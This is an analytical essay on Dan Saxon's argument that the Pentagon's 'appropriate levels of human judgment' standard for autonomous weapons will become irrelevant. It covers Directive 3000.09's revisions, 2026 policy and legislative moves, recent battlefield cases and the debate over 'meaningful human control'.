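# Dan Saxon on the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons

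## What the Directive requires and why "appropriate" was left open

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", governs how the US military develops, buys and uses weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it on 21 November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the revision that took effect on 25 January 2023. The Directive is an internal order that binds the armed services and the department's own agencies, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Its best-known requirement is that these weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither version defines "appropriate".

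Dan Saxon, an international lawyer at Leiden University College in the Netherlands, has examined that phrase in several texts. He first published a ten-page article, *A human touch* (2014), in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, and then a longer chapter with almost the same title, *A human touch* (2016), in a Cambridge University Press volume on autonomous weapons. In his 2016 Leiden thesis, he cites the chapter and criticizes the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in detail. He concludes in the chapter's published summary that the increasing speed of autonomous technology, and the military pressures that come with it, will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant".

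### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" means attack. A drone that flies to a stretch of road, looks for tanks and hits whichever it finds is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship its operator has picked out is semi-autonomous.

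Military writers often describe human control over weapons in terms of a loop. If a person is in the loop, they must approve each attack. If a person is on the loop, the weapon can attack without waiting for their consent, but they can watch and call off the attack. If everyone is out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Directive does not use these terms, but its definition of an autonomous weapon plainly covers the on-the-loop case and is wide enough to include the out-of-the-loop one.

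The drafters made selecting and engaging targets the test because, according to the summary of Saxon's chapter, they saw "lethality" as the function that matters most. It is the point at which human judgment and the law of war both "(currently) apply" (Saxon's brackets). Saxon adopts their definition, which excludes autopilots and other functions that hurt nobody. But "lethality" describes the result loosely, because the Directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

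Saxon says the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is increasingly "a distinction without a difference". His example is the US military's long range anti-ship missile. The United States classes it as semi-autonomous, yet it can fly hundreds of miles after an aircraft releases it, then identify and destroy a target with no human oversight.

Saxon had good reason to complain about the 2012 text, which never defined a "specific target group". The 2023 text says the term includes a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a general class or type of target. So the missile is semi-autonomous if a crew sends it after one flotilla, and autonomous if they send it to find any ship of a certain model, however far it flies unattended. This clarifies the wording more than the practice, because the same missile might do either job, and its category depends on what the department intends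 and on the crew's procedures. For munitions that lock on to a target after launch, both versions rely on tactics and training to "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds only what an operator chose.

### What the standard asks for

The Directive's central clause requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate levels of human judgment. Readers can easily take this to require more than it does.

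The Directive's clause on human judgment requires engineers and buyers to produce weapons that let people exercise judgment, but it does not itself oblige anyone to exercise it. Other paragraphs partly address how people use the weapons. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

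The clause names commanders as well as operators. A commander may decide hours in advance to send a weapon into a certain area, for a certain time, against a certain kind of target, and under the clause's wording that decision can be all or much of the human judgment required. The Department of Defense's 2023 text supports this reading, because under it senior reviewers are to look for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase the 2012 version did not have.

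The Directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. Its definition of autonomous weapons covers systems that, once switched on, attack without further human intervention, and a policy that required approval every time would not need that category. However, in June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Directive's text supports that statement only if being "in the loop" includes having switched the weapon on.

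The Directive sets limits on each engagement. A weapon must complete its attack within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited the time but not the area. The Directive also requires the interface between weapon and operator to be readily understandable to trained people.

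The remaining requirements come from the law of war, which the Directive invokes without setting out its content. Three duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of feasible precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is practicable to verify the target and spare civilians. All three duties call for someone to weigh the situation, and under the Directive that person could be a planner far from the target.

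### Which weapons need senior approval

When the revised Directive came out, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Instead, it requires approval from the top of the department for some weapons and allows the rest to go through ordinary procurement.

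An autonomous weapon needs that approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use). Under the 2023 text, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before development, the reviewers must verify seven things, including that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, respects the limits on time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must verify seven more, and by then tests and training must have demonstrated what was earlier only a design. If an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, environment or targets change substantially, it must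 go through the process again.

Several groups skip this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only materiel targets (objects, not people)
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way, an exemption new in 2023
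- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The 2012 text drew the boundary for base and ship defences slightly differently, by excluding "selecting humans as targets". Under both versions, a weapon that selects people as targets must go to the senior officials, who may approve it, so the exclusion is not a prohibition.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded only the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons.

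### The case for an open term

American officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva meetings of government experts on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United States argued that no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and operational settings, and even between functions of one weapon, since computers do some things better than people. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, reads the standard similarly in its primer on the subject. It takes human judgment to mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

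There is a reasonable case for leaving "appropriate" open, because the right level of human judgment depends on the situation. When a dozen missiles are coming at a warship, the useful human decision is the captain's, to switch on the automatic defences in these waters and against this kind of threat. Making a sailor approve every shot would add little judgment and might lose the ship. But when a drone searches a town for enemy fighters, a commander who approves the mission at breakfast knows very little about who will be in the street at noon. Any fixed level of human judgment would either disable the ship's defences or be reckless in the town. A defender could add that the law of war also relies on words like "excessive" and "feasible", and nobody proposes to replace those with numbers.

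Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the revision merely reused the 2012 clause and so missed "an opportunity to add clarity". The glossaries in both versions define "operating state" and "state transition matrix" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

The official defence does not fully answer the objection. Variation between contexts explains why the department cannot fix one level, but not why it cannot list the factors that level depends on, such as how long the weapon runs unattended or how many civilians are likely to be near. The comparison with "excessive" is also weaker than it sounds, because courts, military manuals and decades of argument between states have partly defined that word. The Directive leaves "appropriate" to a handful of officials and does not require them to publish their decisions or reasons, so outsiders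 cannot work out from past cases what passes. Requiring these officials to check for human judgment does guard against carelessness, but it is circular as a definition because the first item on their list repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", and he was right about the central clause, where the only change was from "shall be designed" to "will be designed". In its announcement, the Department of Defense attributed the update to ten years of changes in the department and the world, and to its own rules on reissuing directives. The document grew from 15 pages to 24. The additions include the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to advise on the process. Breaking Defense found that the additions imposed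 no major new limits.

The 2023 definitions replace the 2012 terms "human operator" and "human-supervised" with "operator" and "operator-supervised". As the text stands, a machine still could not be the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The word "human" also remains in the standard itself.

Some less noticeable edits probably matter more. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The 2012 text also said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets if it lost its communications link. The 2023 text drops this rule. The effect may be small, since a weapon built to do that would presumably now count as autonomous and go to senior review, but a review process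 has replaced an outright ban on the design.

### The 2026 rewrite and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the Directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated version, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to speed up the adoption of AI and reduce "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it calls for the new Directive to respect the chain of command. It never mentions human judgment. The nearest idea is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a supervisor on the loop. The memorandum doesn't require the department to either keep or drop the old phrase.

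A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth. He asked what would mitigate the risks if a quick rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed six questions, including one about friendly fire, and asked for answers by 26 June.

Others wanted the update to fix the Directive's definitions. An article in Just Security on 24 July, while the update was pending, argued for tightening them without a complete overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, went further and proposed treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Both complaints resemble the one Saxon made ten years earlier.

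By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new version was publicly known, though the department may have finished one without releasing it. The latest public version, from 2023, still contains the phrase.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has moved to put the phrase into law. Its draft of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This would go further than the Directive, which requires designers to make judgment possible, because the department would be answerable for whether people use it.

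The draft also includes some of what Human Rights Watch had asked for. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them, have fail-safes for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Read strictly, this would rule out a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. But the draft would still leave open how much judgment is appropriate, and a weapon with all these features could attack without anyone's approval. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it would do little to limit autonomous weapons in general.

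Most of the language comes from a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The text also includes substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's provision as an attempt to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee included a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

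None of this appears to have become law by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary of the spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists committee and floor action on the House version, H.R. 8800, but no final agreement between the chambers.

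## Saxon's argument that speed will make the standard irrelevant

Even if Congress puts the phrase into law, Saxon's prediction will apply to the statute as much as to the Directive, because it concerns how fast weapons act and how armed forces compete. Most of the reasoning behind it is in his Leiden thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016). Put together, the thesis and the chapter's published summary argue roughly as follows:

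1. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is fading, so nobody can infer from a weapon's label how much a person really decides.
2. Autonomous weapons, and swarms above all, exchange information and act faster than people can follow.
3. Armed forces gain by acting first, so "military necessity and advantage" will push them to let people intervene less.
4. People will therefore have fewer and fewer chances to exercise judgment, and the standard will stay on paper with very little left to protect.

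Saxon's conclusion also depends on an assumption he never quite states, that the judgment worth protecting happens while the weapon is operating. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### The fading line

The chapter's summary uses a long-range anti-ship missile as its example, and in the thesis Saxon adds the F-35 fighter, which was still in testing when he wrote. The pilot of an older jet such as the F-16 has to interpret what several sensors report and work out whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. The F-35's computers merge the data and present the result, so the pilot no longer makes that judgment. Denny Traas, a colonel on the Dutch defence staff, told Saxon in an interview: "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know." Saxon argues that at supersonic speed, a jet that technically has a man in the loop starts to look like an autonomous system.

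The F-35 example doesn't really work as a point about classification. The Directive classifies weapons by who selects and engages the target, and in an F-35 the pilot still does both. But the example does show that a person can formally make the decision while a machine supplies nearly everything they base it on. That problem matters a good deal for targeting software, and it would remain even if the Pentagon's definitions were perfect.

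SoSITE, a research programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supports his argument better. One pilot would command a group of uncrewed aircraft, which would send back "only a limited amount of information" before the pilot decided to attack. Saxon finds this hard to distinguish from a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon still uses the label "semi-autonomous". In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee about Swarm Forge, a "semi-autonomous swarm development program" then in testing (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The label is accurate if an operator picks every target. But if the swarm finds forty vehicles, ranks them and offers the top five, it is debatable whether an operator who accepts all five has selected the targets.

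### Speed, and the pressure to use it

Saxon argues that autonomous weapons differ from earlier forces in their independence and in how quickly they pass on information and carry out decisions. He is answering the objection that commanders have always relied on forces they could not watch, as in the Second World War, when they directed units spread over several continents and oceans. Swarms make this independence and speed harder to manage because their vehicles coordinate among themselves without waiting for an operator, using algorithms that grew out of models of flocking birds and schooling fish. He cites research suggesting that larger and faster swarms are harder to control, and that monitoring several robots can be more than one person can mentally handle.

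He also describes a design that reduces the operator's workload. Software adjusts the tasks of individual vehicles, while people update the overall plan from time to time. Because the software makes the faster adjustments, the operator is less likely to be overwhelmed and make mistakes. But this limits human judgment to the overall plan and leaves particular cases to the software, and whether that is acceptable depends a lot on what those cases are.

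The thesis supports its claim about military advantage mostly with doctrine and remarks by people in the field. NATO doctrine calls for forces to keep up a higher rate of activity than the opponent. A computer scientist at a 2016 meeting in Geneva said that "man-in-the-loop" means "you lose". These sources show what military people want, but they can't show what armed forces will do. Still, the argument follows the logic of an arms race, in which a force that would prefer slower weapons may feel compelled to use fast ones if its enemy has them.

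American policy in 2026 fits Saxon's argument. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" on AI, and mentioned targeting cycles among its advantages (Lee, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). The Pentagon's January memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement of appropriate human judgment, as Human Rights Watch noted in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), although the Directive stayed in force.

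### The exchange with Schmitt and Thurnher

The main reply to Saxon comes from two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom he quotes in the thesis. They wrote in 2013 that humans are "never really 'out of the loop'", because people decide when and where to deploy a weapon and what limits to program into it.

Schmitt (2013) had made much the same case on his own a little earlier, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He wrote that a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free", since somebody has to set its parameters. He expected such weapons to attack only targets that met preset criteria, inside an area that operators had chosen. Two of his examples are a tank formation in remote desert and warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. If the area has no civilians, a weapon that cannot recognize a civilian endangers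 none, and the commander who chose the area has made nearly all the judgments that the law of war requires.

Saxon answers that some weapons react and use force at speeds that "effectively prohibit human influence or intervention". When that happens, he says, soldiers, operators and commanders are in effect out of the loop, whatever they decided earlier.

Both sides can be right about the facts, because they disagree about when the judgment has to take place. If a decision before activation counts, speed alone cannot make the standard irrelevant, since the quality of the commander's choice of area, target and time doesn't depend on whether the weapon then takes two minutes or two microseconds to fire. But if people must be able to judge during the attack, any weapon that is fast enough will make the standard irrelevant, regardless of training.

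The Pentagon considers the earlier decision enough. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive, says that appropriate judgment means "an informed human decision before the use of force" (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). He imagines an air-to-air missile that looks for its own target and nobody can overrule after launch. He thinks this missile would meet the standard because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched it.

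On this reading Saxon's prediction fails, but if switching the weapon on were enough, the standard would have had little effect to begin with, because somebody always does that and every weapon would pass. The most important word in Horowitz's definition is therefore "informed". A commander's decision is informed to the extent that they can foresee what the weapon will encounter. Saxon seems to recognize that humans keep some role even in the worst case, since he writes in the thesis that they will at best be "programmers of the law". He thinks this is a poor substitute for reasoning about the case at hand.

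But a decision made early and calmly can easily be better than one made late and under pressure. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. People were in the loop at the decisive moment, with accurate data in front of them, and still got it wrong. Schmitt uses the case to show that having a man in the loop doesn't solve every problem, and Saxon cites it as a warning about dividing work badly between people and machines.

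### A ship's gun and a searching swarm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds, which is long enough for an operator to check the track, ask whether any friendly aircraft is nearby and decide whether to fire. If twenty missiles arrive together, the operator has only 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 seconds for each, and in practice less, because aiming and firing the gun also takes time. In general, one operator facing *n* missiles has *d* / (*v* × *n*) seconds per missile, where *d* is the detection distance and *v* is the speed. Four operators would have ten seconds per missile if they could divide the missiles among themselves without confusion. If the missiles flew twice as fast, they would have five.

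The US Navy has a weapon for this situation, the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun it has deployed since 1980. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track. Navy ships have used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

Phalanx in automatic mode fails the standard if judgment must happen during the attack, because a sailor might manage to switch it off but could not assess twenty missiles one by one. It easily meets the standard if a decision beforehand counts, because the operator turns it on with the threat already in view and the decision is only seconds or minutes old when the gun fires. Almost anything that flies straight at a warship at a missile's speed is a weapon.

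Saxon does not object to Phalanx either. In a footnote he says that such defensive systems are less likely to "implicate complex values" than offensive weapons aimed at people or crewed targets. Phalanx is about as fast as any weapon, so if he can accept it, speed can't be his only objection.

For comparison, a commander might send an offensive swarm of fifty drones to search 400 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers over six hours (these numbers are also invented). If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, the swarm reports 300 an hour, or one every twelve seconds. A single supervisor could hardly give each one real thought, so the swarm does badly under the standard if judgment must happen during the attack.

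The argument is also weak on the other reading. The commander relied on that morning's intelligence, and five hours later a launcher may be parked beside a clinic, or families may be fleeing along the road it uses. Proportionality depends on facts that did not exist when the commander decided. A drone that took a full minute to fire would have the same problem, because the commander's information would still be out of date.

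So the swarm is dangerous mainly because of how long it runs, how much ground it covers and how many targets it finds. Speed matters because of the military pressure to strike before a target is lost. Nobody has to respond to a parked launcher within twelve seconds, but it may fire or drive away while a force waits. Jamming adds to the pressure. Horowitz says that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. A broken radio link cuts off a slow drone from its supervisor as completely as a fast one.

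Saxon's argument is therefore stronger if it rests on both speed and a trend from situations like the ship's towards situations like the swarm's. There is some evidence of such a trend. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, describes proposals to extend autonomous targeting beyond "constrained air-defense envelopes" into ground operations and cities. The Directive's 2023 limits on the time and area of each engagement are meant to address this problem, but they only have to match the commander's intentions, and a commander may intend an engagement to last six hours.

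### Evidence from 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns targeting software rather than autonomous weapons. The software sorts intelligence and suggests what to strike, and then a person orders the strike. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared the two and found that both affect the role of people in targeting decisions, though they differ in the scope of their use. The Directive's clause on weapon design clearly covers autonomous weapons but does not clearly cover the software. If targeting software leaves people too little time to think, that supports Saxon's general worry about speed, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons have already made the standard irrelevant.

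In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, Maven Smart System, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Stanley told the House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had in just weeks enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets", and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the statement, he said the time to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He presumably meant two different stages of the work, but he did not define either.

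These numbers don't measure human judgment. Even if the strikes were spread over all 75 days between the start of the war and Stanley's testimony, they would average about 170 targets a day. Ten teams sharing the reviews, each working a twelve-hour shift, would have around 40 minutes per target. One officer reviewing them all in a twelve-hour shift would have about four minutes. Stanley didn't say how long anyone looked at a target before approving it, which would be more informative. He did say that the tools "amplify human judgment".

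Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander of the Iran war, said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He may well be right, but that would not show how good the decisions were. Congress was not well placed to check. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop, but the headline suggests that his colleagues knew little.

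The worst known error of the war was a strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed at least 175 people, mostly children, according to Common Dreams. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible. House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Without those answers, nobody can fairly cite Minab as proof that speed displaced human judgment, since people with plenty of time to check an old target list can also miss a school.

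Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The issue, well put in a Russian summary of the coverage, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), is whether the person who decides has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The witnesses probably spoke at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Their concern is close to Saxon's, but their warning is much weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

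A Russian strike in Ukraine is a clearer case of a machine acting alone. On 6 July a drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine had documented, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which relays a New York Times report. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the drone's software was trained to recognize propane tanks and selected some at the station as targets, but the drone missed them and hit a wall.

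Semafor's headline called the drone "fully autonomous" (Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The Directive does not bind Russia, but under its definitions the drone might count as semi-autonomous if the operators chose this particular station as the target and the software chose only which part of it to hit. That uncertainty is good evidence for Saxon's claim that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is fading, but the attack is poor evidence for his claim about speed, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the drone worked alone in order to react faster.

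Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, opposes letting AI decide whether to fire in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he recalls that his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all pointed to the same conclusion, so he authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks that AI might have flagged the contradictions, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

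This matters for the claim about military advantage because a weapon that quickly shoots the wrong people is no advantage, and soldiers who would have to fight beside it have their own reasons to resist it. But Ramos also says that the temptation to remove people is "real and growing", so he accepts that the trend exists but disputes that it is wise.

### What would confirm or refute the prediction

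Saxon said that the standard would "eventually" become irrelevant but gave no date, so the fact that it has lasted until 2026 doesn't refute him. The most useful evidence would come from watching people at work. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure and within a chain of command.

For targeting software, the military could record how long reviewers spend on each suggestion and how many they reject. In Gaza, Israeli approvals took only a few seconds, according to a +972 Magazine report cited by Responsible Statecraft. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, since the software might be right, but planting false targets in an exercise would remove the ambiguity. It would strongly support Saxon if reviewers caught most of the false targets at five minutes each and almost none at ten seconds.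 Equal results at both speeds would count against his argument.

For autonomous weapons, the outcomes of the Pentagon's senior reviews would be better evidence. The standard would have had some effect if officials had ever rejected a weapon, slowed it down or shortened its missions because it left too little room for judgment. Saxon would look right if they had approved every fast weapon and counted the order to launch as enough judgment, even though the department could truthfully report full compliance. An expert interviewed by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) fears a similar result from the bill in Congress, which could preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control erodes.

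Swarm Forge may provide an early test of Saxon's argument. It could show whether operators still turn down targets as the swarms get larger, and whether the department keeps the programme semi-autonomous once a rival fields a swarm that attacks without human approval.

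## How the standard compares with meaningful human control

Many people who share Saxon's fear that human decisions will disappear from warfare hope that a different standard, "meaningful human control", will prevent it. Article 36, a British campaign group, has asked for such control over individual attacks, and by 2015 governments including the Netherlands were using the phrase at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Saxon argues in his thesis that this standard will do no better than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

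### What its advocates want

The Oxford researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing paper for the Geneva meeting of April 2016. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, isn't really in control. The second is harder for armed forces to meet, because they could meet the first by putting a person in front of a screen.

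Neither premise settles how much control is enough. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" as a placeholder, a sign that governments still have to work out what form of control they want. They do list what would increase it:

- technology that is predictable and reliable, and that people can question about why it acted
- accurate information for the user about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings
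- a person who starts the process while that information is still current, and some means of stepping in in time
- people who answer for the results

Meaningful human control, as Roff and Moyes describe it, is more permissive than the phrase suggests. When a weapon is too fast for people, they would let "another system, process, or human" intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

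Roff and Moyes are stricter than the Pentagon about who must judge, and how often. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, puts the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack, and that a general's orders for a whole operation can't replace it. On their reading, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

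Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has fixed how big one attack can be. If an army treats a swarm's six-hour search of 400 square kilometres as a single attack, one order covers everything the swarm hits. They see this as a reason to adopt the new standard, because telling armies to obey existing law isn't enough if new technology can stretch the law's terms. This is a good answer to governments that consider existing law sufficient, although a requirement of control "over attacks" can be stretched in the same way until someone defines an attack.

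Others have tried to be more precise. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drafted five conditions in the same Cambridge volume as Saxon's chapter, and Saxon quotes them in the thesis. A commander or operator must:

1. be fully aware of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack
2. be able to notice and respond to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate
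3. take an active mental part in the attack
4. have enough time to think about the targets, the need for the attack, and its likely incidental and possible accidental effects
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. The second is that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The third is that design, testing and training ensure effective control over the weapon's use.

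Sharkey wants people to be thinking during the attack, whereas an operator could meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control entirely before launch. Horowitz later read the Directive as calling for an informed decision before the use of force, which is close to the first component of that definition. So "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean almost the same thing, depending on who defines them.

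### Saxon's objections to both phrases

Saxon raises three objections, and he directs them at the Pentagon's phrase as well as the campaigners'.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" can both be read in many ways. "Meaningful" might describe the operator's moral reasoning, how closely they direct the weapon, or the result of a whole campaign. It is also unclear whether programming the weapon counts as control. Israel's delegation observed in 2015 that even the states using "meaningful human control" understood it differently, and Ireland endorsed both "effective" and "meaningful" human control.

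This is true, but it is also true of accepted legal terms such as "feasible", so the important question is whether anyone will later work out what the phrase means. Governments argue about control in Geneva partly in public, with campaigners and the Red Cross present, whereas the Pentagon can decide in private what is "appropriate". The objection is therefore stronger against the Directive than against meaningful human control.

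Saxon's second objection is that neither phrase is a legal standard or has any basis in international law, so arguing about them distracts from whether the weapons are lawful. This is a fair description of the phrases but a weak argument against a proposed treaty, because a new rule need not match existing law. In 1995, states added a protocol against blinding laser weapons to the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, and the fact that it was a new rule was no reason to object to it. The Directive doesn't need a basis in international law either, because it is an internal policy.

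Finally, Saxon complains that the phrases draw attention away from technology and design. He asks whether cruder weapons always need more control, and whether a very sophisticated one might need almost none as long as the outcome was "meaningful". He notes that another scholar, Mark Roorda, expects commanders to restrict sophisticated weapons more, because they understand them less. A slogan can't settle these questions, but Roff and Moyes begin with design and devote a stage of their scheme to what happens before a war, and the Directive's central clause is an instruction to designers. Saxon could make the better complaint that both are too general to help an engineer.

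### His objections to the detailed definitions

Saxon calls Sharkey's conditions admirable but impractical, and says they "lie outside the law". No rule requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and in most combat nobody could know that their picture was complete. He is right about this, and Sharkey would have to drop the word "full".

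Saxon is less convincing about artillery. He says the second condition would immediately outlaw artillery, rockets and any missile that nobody can reprogram in flight, and that the fifth has similar problems. That follows if each shell counts as an attack, since nobody can call back a shell. But if the attack is the whole bombardment, an observer can see a school bus arrive and tell the gunners to stop. Article 57 already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Sharkey's fifth condition would ensure they had the means to do so.

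The third condition would prohibit Phalanx in automatic mode, because nobody could take an active mental part in the attack. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least thirty countries with supervised defensive systems of this kind, so a treaty on Sharkey's terms would probably fail unless it made an exception for them. That exception wouldn't be hard to write, since the Directive already exempts many such defences from senior review.

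Saxon objects to the fourth condition because the law requires attackers to consider incidental harm to civilians but not "possible accidental effects". Yet he gives a reason to want this addition in the same chapter of his thesis. He explains that software doesn't break the way a machine part does, and that design errors can make systems interact unpredictably. He advises developers to assume that a weapon's software is faulty until rigorous tests prove otherwise. If developers should assume this, a commander should surely consider accidents too.

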